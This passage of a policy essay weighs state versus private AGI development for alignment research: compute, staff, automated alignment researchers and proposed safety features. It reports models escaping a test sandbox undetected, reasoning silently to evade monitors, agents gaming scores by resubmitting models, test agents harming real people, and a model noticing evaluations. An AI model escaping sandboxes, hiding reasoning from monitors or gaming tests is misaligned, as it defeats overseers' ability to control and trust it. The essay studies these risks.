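The United States once gave an ally a formal veto over a weapon of this importance. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the atomic bomb against third parties without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945 with little discussion. The agreement was secret, and most members of Congress did not know about it when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which stopped the sharing of nuclear information with Britain. Britain gave up the veto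 in 1948. An ally that wanted a lasting say over AGI would do better to secure it in a public treaty approved by the Senate.

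## What alignment research needs and who can supply it

A government or an ally with a veto can block a dangerous AGI, but someone still has to work out how to build a safe one. Researchers working on this need access to the strongest models, computing power, skilled colleagues and time before the next jump in capability. They also need to pursue several independent lines of work and publish openly so that others can check their results.

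### Access to the strongest models

Some alignment failures appear only in the most capable models, so a method that works on a weak model may fail on a more capable one. Staff at a frontier developer can study its newest model before release. Outsiders can do this only if the developer gives them access.

Britain offers the best example of what a government can learn with such access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside a government ministry, calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. In December 2026 it published findings on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what an AI system is doing. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading the second model's actions and written reasoning. Tests before release indicate that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, according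 to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI had warned of this in May, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some of the properties are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected.

*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. A monitor that reads written reasoning would have detected none of that work.

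In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

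Google DeepMind and OpenAI found similar declines in their own models, so the companies could have learned much of this without a government. AISI could run the same tests on unreleased models from competing developers and publish the comparison. A company could hardly do this, because its rivals have little reason to hand over their unreleased models. But AISI depends on the developers' cooperation, and it did not disclose who made one of the models. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes clear that it is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

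A state project would give its own alignment staff full access without negotiation. Everyone else would need a clearance, and a foreign institute like AISI might lose access.

Government testers can also cause accidents. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before it resumed most of its testing. AISI had no product to launch, so commercial haste is probably not the only reason testers leave out such precautions.

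### Computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never got anything close to 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. The New Yorker later reported that the team got only 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. OpenAI has since described the pledge as covering safety work across the company.

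The promise was too vague to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. The promise also referred to OpenAI's computing power as of July 2023. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that this computing power grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025. If the pledge covered only chips that OpenAI already had, even the full 20% would have been little more than 1% of the company's total by the end of 2025.

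Anthropic published more recent figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development in one week of July, according to the EconoTimes article *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. One week is a small sample, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, though it plans to let outside evaluators check such figures from inside the company. A small share of a large company's computing power can still be a lot. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. If half of them did research, which was roughly the proportion at OpenAI, 6% of that half would be about 36,000 chips.

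Giving safety research a larger share of compute could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the modelled risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Cutting capability research as well lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point. As with Gan's model of the race, the size of these effects depends on assumptions that nobody can yet test.

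A state project with no customers could use all its chips for research, which at OpenAI's 2025 proportions would roughly double the computing power available for research. But directors racing China might use the whole increase for capability work, and they could refuse an alignment team's requests as easily as OpenAI's executives did. Whether the developer is private or state-run, a rule reserving a share of computing power for alignment research would have to define that share precisely and let an outsider check it.

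Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing jobs so that auditors can check what the chips were used for. They think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to confirm a large cut in capability research, such as their example of a fall from 66% to 20% of a company's computing power. It might not be enough to protect a safety programme as small as Anthropic's.

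### Skilled staff

OpenAI has also struggled to keep its safety staff. Johannes Heidecke, who ran its safety systems team, left in July 2026. He was the sixth senior safety figure to leave in two years, according to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026). In February, OpenAI had dissolved its Mission Alignment team and moved the six members to research and product teams. It later put its safety staff under a vice president responsible for both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would involve them earlier in decisions about models and releases. It may well do so, but the new structure also makes safety staff less independent of the people whose work they assess.

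Many of those who left OpenAI continued the same work elsewhere. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, moved to Anthropic and built an alignment team there. Fortune (2024) names Jan Hendrik Kirchner among the other safety researchers who left that year, and by 2026 he was at Anthropic, helping to run its main study of automated alignment research. They stayed in alignment research because another frontier developer wanted to hire them.

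A state project could bring together the best researchers from every company, but it would probably lose some of them, including foreign citizens who could not get a clearance and people who want to publish. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, expects that government restrictions on publishing would lead a significant number of researchers to work elsewhere. AISI has recruited a capable team, but it lets its researchers publish.

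### Automated researchers

A shortage of alignment researchers would matter less if AI could do their work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 could correct ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

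Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and post the score for the others to see. They could not see the test questions or have the model copy a stronger one. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

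For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test that the agents did not know about. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also proposed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because only they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, and because the winning method was the best of about 150 noisy results. Still, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

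A second experiment was closer to what a frontier developer would need. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues caught these attempts, but warn that agents that tried harder to avoid detection might manipulate the tests. They add that agents cannot improve on a failure nobody has a test for. Those failures probably matter most for loss of control, because a developer can refuse to release a model that fails a known test.

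Any project with a strong model could automate research in this way, and so could outsiders, as long as companies sell access to their models. The code is public, and running five agents for 48 hours cost just under $1,000 in model fees, plus the cost of the chips. If a state project kept its best models to itself, universities and foreign institutes would have to use weaker models.

### Time before the next capability step

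Mark Chen has written that OpenAI now trains models much faster and releases them much more often, and that this makes safety work harder than ever to coordinate. Mills reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) that industry insiders doubt the race can be reconciled with safety.

Researchers are adapting to shorter deadlines. Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside neural networks, and for years its main aim was to explain completely how models work. On 3 December 2026 it described a shift towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives several reasons. A complete explanation had proved difficult, whereas tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were already good enough to use in Anthropic's monitors, though not as its main defence. The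 team also worries that models increasingly reason without writing anything down, which makes tools for looking inside them more urgent. Time pressure is therefore only part of the explanation, but the team would have had less reason to change its plans if it had expected slow AI progress over the next ten years.

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted about six weeks in total. Even the research that Anthropic's team now favours can take a year longer than that, so voluntary pauses of this length help much more with security fixes than with alignment research. A binding speed limit could give researchers more time, and so could a state project whose leaders were willing to give up some of their lead.

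### Several independent approaches

Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, so it is useful to have teams that disagree, but competition between companies does not guarantee disagreement. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems, as Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The two rival teams probably made the same change partly because the old aim was unrealistic and partly because both were short of time.

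Automation could further reduce the variety of methods. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy relied on the same basic technique, and 95% of those for power seeking relied on a different one. The lack of variety did not seem to hurt their scores, but the study could only score methods on failures that people already understood.

A state project could pay for slow or unfashionable research that no company would support. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a separate team for each approach the project pursues. But the teams would share a director and a budget, so one decision could end all the slow work. A government can also fund independent research without running an AGI project, as Britain does through its Alignment Project.

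### Publishing methods and keeping capabilities secret

Methods improve when other people can use them. In 2026 Anthropic published the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. A LessWrong post then introduced an improvement. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, used it to build a better version of the technique, which they released with its code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The team released trained versions for popular open models, so outsiders can test the method without access to Claude's internals.

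In the study of automated researchers, the five agents working on sycophancy closed 23% of the gap to a perfect score when they could read one another's results, and 17% when they could not. They closed 29% with a review of the existing literature and 21% without one. Each figure comes from a single run, so this is only weak evidence that research goes faster when people can build on each other's work.

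Private developers publish a good deal, though they choose what to leave out, as METR found at Anthropic. A classified project would publish much less. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay about state AGI projects, proposes that governments publish their alignment code, training procedures and tests, but keep secret whatever makes models more capable. If China adopted a safer American method, it would be less likely to lose control of its own AI, and Americans would benefit too. The essay argues that the United States would lose almost nothing by publishing, because alignment methods do not help anyone train bigger models.

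That is too optimistic, because alignment and capability overlap. Training on human ratings, for example, has made models both better behaved and more useful. The essay acknowledges this and proposes removing sensitive details where possible and otherwise accepting a small loss. It doesn't consider that an army can use an AI for more purposes once it can trust the AI to follow orders. A method that makes a rival's AI more obedient could therefore strengthen the rival, or help its leader replace soldiers who might refuse orders. Publishing exactly how a monitor works could also help a model or a hacker evade it.

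Even so, the exchange looks worthwhile for tests and most training methods, because a loss of control in China could harm Americans as much as one at home. Details of monitors already in use are better shared only with trusted evaluators. The essay concedes that no agency would publish its methods voluntarily, so legislators would have to require it before a project's national security exemptions became established.

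### Seven safety features for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features to make a centralised AGI project less dangerous if the US government creates one. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development.

| Feature | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| Escalation of information | Technical staff report at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power and whenever a listed capability appears. They can also use a protected channel for dissent |
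| Pause protocols | Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run immediately, and so can the president |
| Board with binding authority | Civilian experts approve or reject large training runs and internal uses of new models |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks safety practices and another estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage |
| Geopolitics division | Officials who are not building the AGI track foreign progress and plan for crises |
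| Verification | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI |
| Limits on automated research | The board approves limits on the authority of AI researchers and on how much they may speed up the work |

Hastings-Woodhouse offers two models for escalating information. One is CRITIC, the system that carries urgent intelligence to the president, which in its first year cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The other, a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is more useful here, because OpenAI's top executives received their employees' warnings and went ahead anyway. The procedure lets an employee take a technical objection to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, and appeal against the decision. An AGI project's dissent channel would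 work best if managers had to pause the disputed work until the panel ruled. Employees would also need better legal protection, since current law covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove about an AI that has not yet done any harm.

The pause protocols borrow from Toyota, where anyone on the production line can stop it. Stopping an AGI training run would be much more expensive, so managers would have a strong incentive to restart it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants longer halts to require approval from more senior officials. She also wants a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that it is safe to continue, before training resumes. These rules could conflict if an official refused to extend a halt before anyone had made the safety case. The pause would hold only if training stayed off until the board had accepted a safety case. A single project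 would help because one threshold for pausing would cover all domestic development, so no American competitor could profit by ignoring it, although the project's leaders could still argue that China would.

The board would need more power than its closest precedent, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. That board has up to five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, but the Department of Energy may reject its recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress make an AGI board's decisions binding. A president could still try to remove its members, as President Trump removed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025. Congress could discourage this by barring the project from spending money on any training run that a full, Senate-confirmed board had not approved. Firing members would then block new training runs until the Senate confirmed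 replacements.

Auditors would have the same problem. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, but Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. It would help if auditors reported directly to Congress and project leaders could not edit their reports. The risk estimates would be even easier to influence, because nobody has a proven way to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and a team that wanted to please its superiors could always find reasons for a lower number. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal separates the people who estimate risk from those who manage it. It would also help if the team made predictions about the next stage of development that Congress could later check against what happened.

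The geopolitics division is meant to prevent a race based on bad intelligence. Several Manhattan Project scientists later came to believe that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests housing the division in the Defense Department, which seems unwise if the department also runs the project, since a report that China was close to AGI would help it get money. An agency with no stake in the project would be a better choice. The division would also plan for an internal coup, and somebody outside the executive branch should hold that plan, because the plotters might include the people responsible for carrying out the plan.

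Verification work would face less day-to-day pressure, because it could take place outside the secret project and with other countries' help. The American and Soviet governments jointly tested ways to monitor each other's nuclear explosions in 1988, while they were still rivals. AI is harder to check, because an inspector who walks through a data centre cannot see whether its chips are doing permitted work. One proposal is to build chips that block forbidden computations, and its supporters think they could build convincing prototypes in about 18 months. The work might start too late, after leaders had decided that an agreement was impossible. A separate budget from the beginning would make this less likely, and Congress could provide one now, even without an AGI project.

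Limits on automated research would probably be the hardest to keep, because using AI systems as researchers could give a project its largest lead. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to do 30 times as much reviewing to keep up. She proposes a hard limit on the speed-up, but speed is difficult to measure and open to dispute. A limit on the share of computing power that AI-led research may use would be easier to audit. In the same week of July, Anthropic put its own share at about 12% of its research and development computing power. Even a well-enforced limit would depend on people understanding what the AI systems were doing, which AISI found is becoming harder.

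Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more capable than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. Most of these rules do not depend on state ownership or a merger. Congress could make dissent channels, checkpoints and audits conditions of a licence for private developers, and set the same pause threshold for all of them.

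### If alignment is easy, hard or very hard

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that making advanced AI safe could turn out to be anything from very easy to impossible. Whether lightly regulated private development or state control is safer depends a great deal on how hard the problem is.

If alignment is easy, developers can correct failures as they find them, with automated researchers doing much of the work. Private companies could manage this, and their customers and rivals would help them find the failures. Most of the remaining danger would come from theft, misuse and a seizure of power. Merging the companies' projects might protect the model weights better, but it would also give fewer people control of a reliably obedient AGI, so private development would probably be safer.

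If alignment is hard but solvable, all six needs matter. Private development does well on independent approaches and publication, but badly on time and a guaranteed share of computing power. A binding limit on the speed of development and a legal right of access for a body like AISI would fix much of this without a merger. If Congress could not agree on such rules, the case for a state project would be stronger, provided that its leaders would use a lead for safety. A careful private developer is also most valuable if alignment is hard but solvable. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks well of Anthropic if the problems are difficult but its methods can solve them, and thinks the outlook is grim for everyone if its methods cannot.

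If alignment is very hard, neither arrangement will solve it before someone can build AGI, and the only safe choice is to wait. Competing companies are unlikely to wait for years voluntarily. A government could order them to, but it would also need an agreement with China that both sides could verify. A centralised project would make the order easier to carry out at home, but a president who had created the project to win a race might be especially reluctant to give it.

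Hastings-Woodhouse wants a project to keep checking which of these cases it is in, for example by testing whether a fix for deception still works as models get larger. Chen and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging because their methods carried over to larger open models, though those were still far smaller than a frontier model. The most capable models are also becoming harder to test. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and a model that behaves better when it suspects a test can make alignment look easier than it is.
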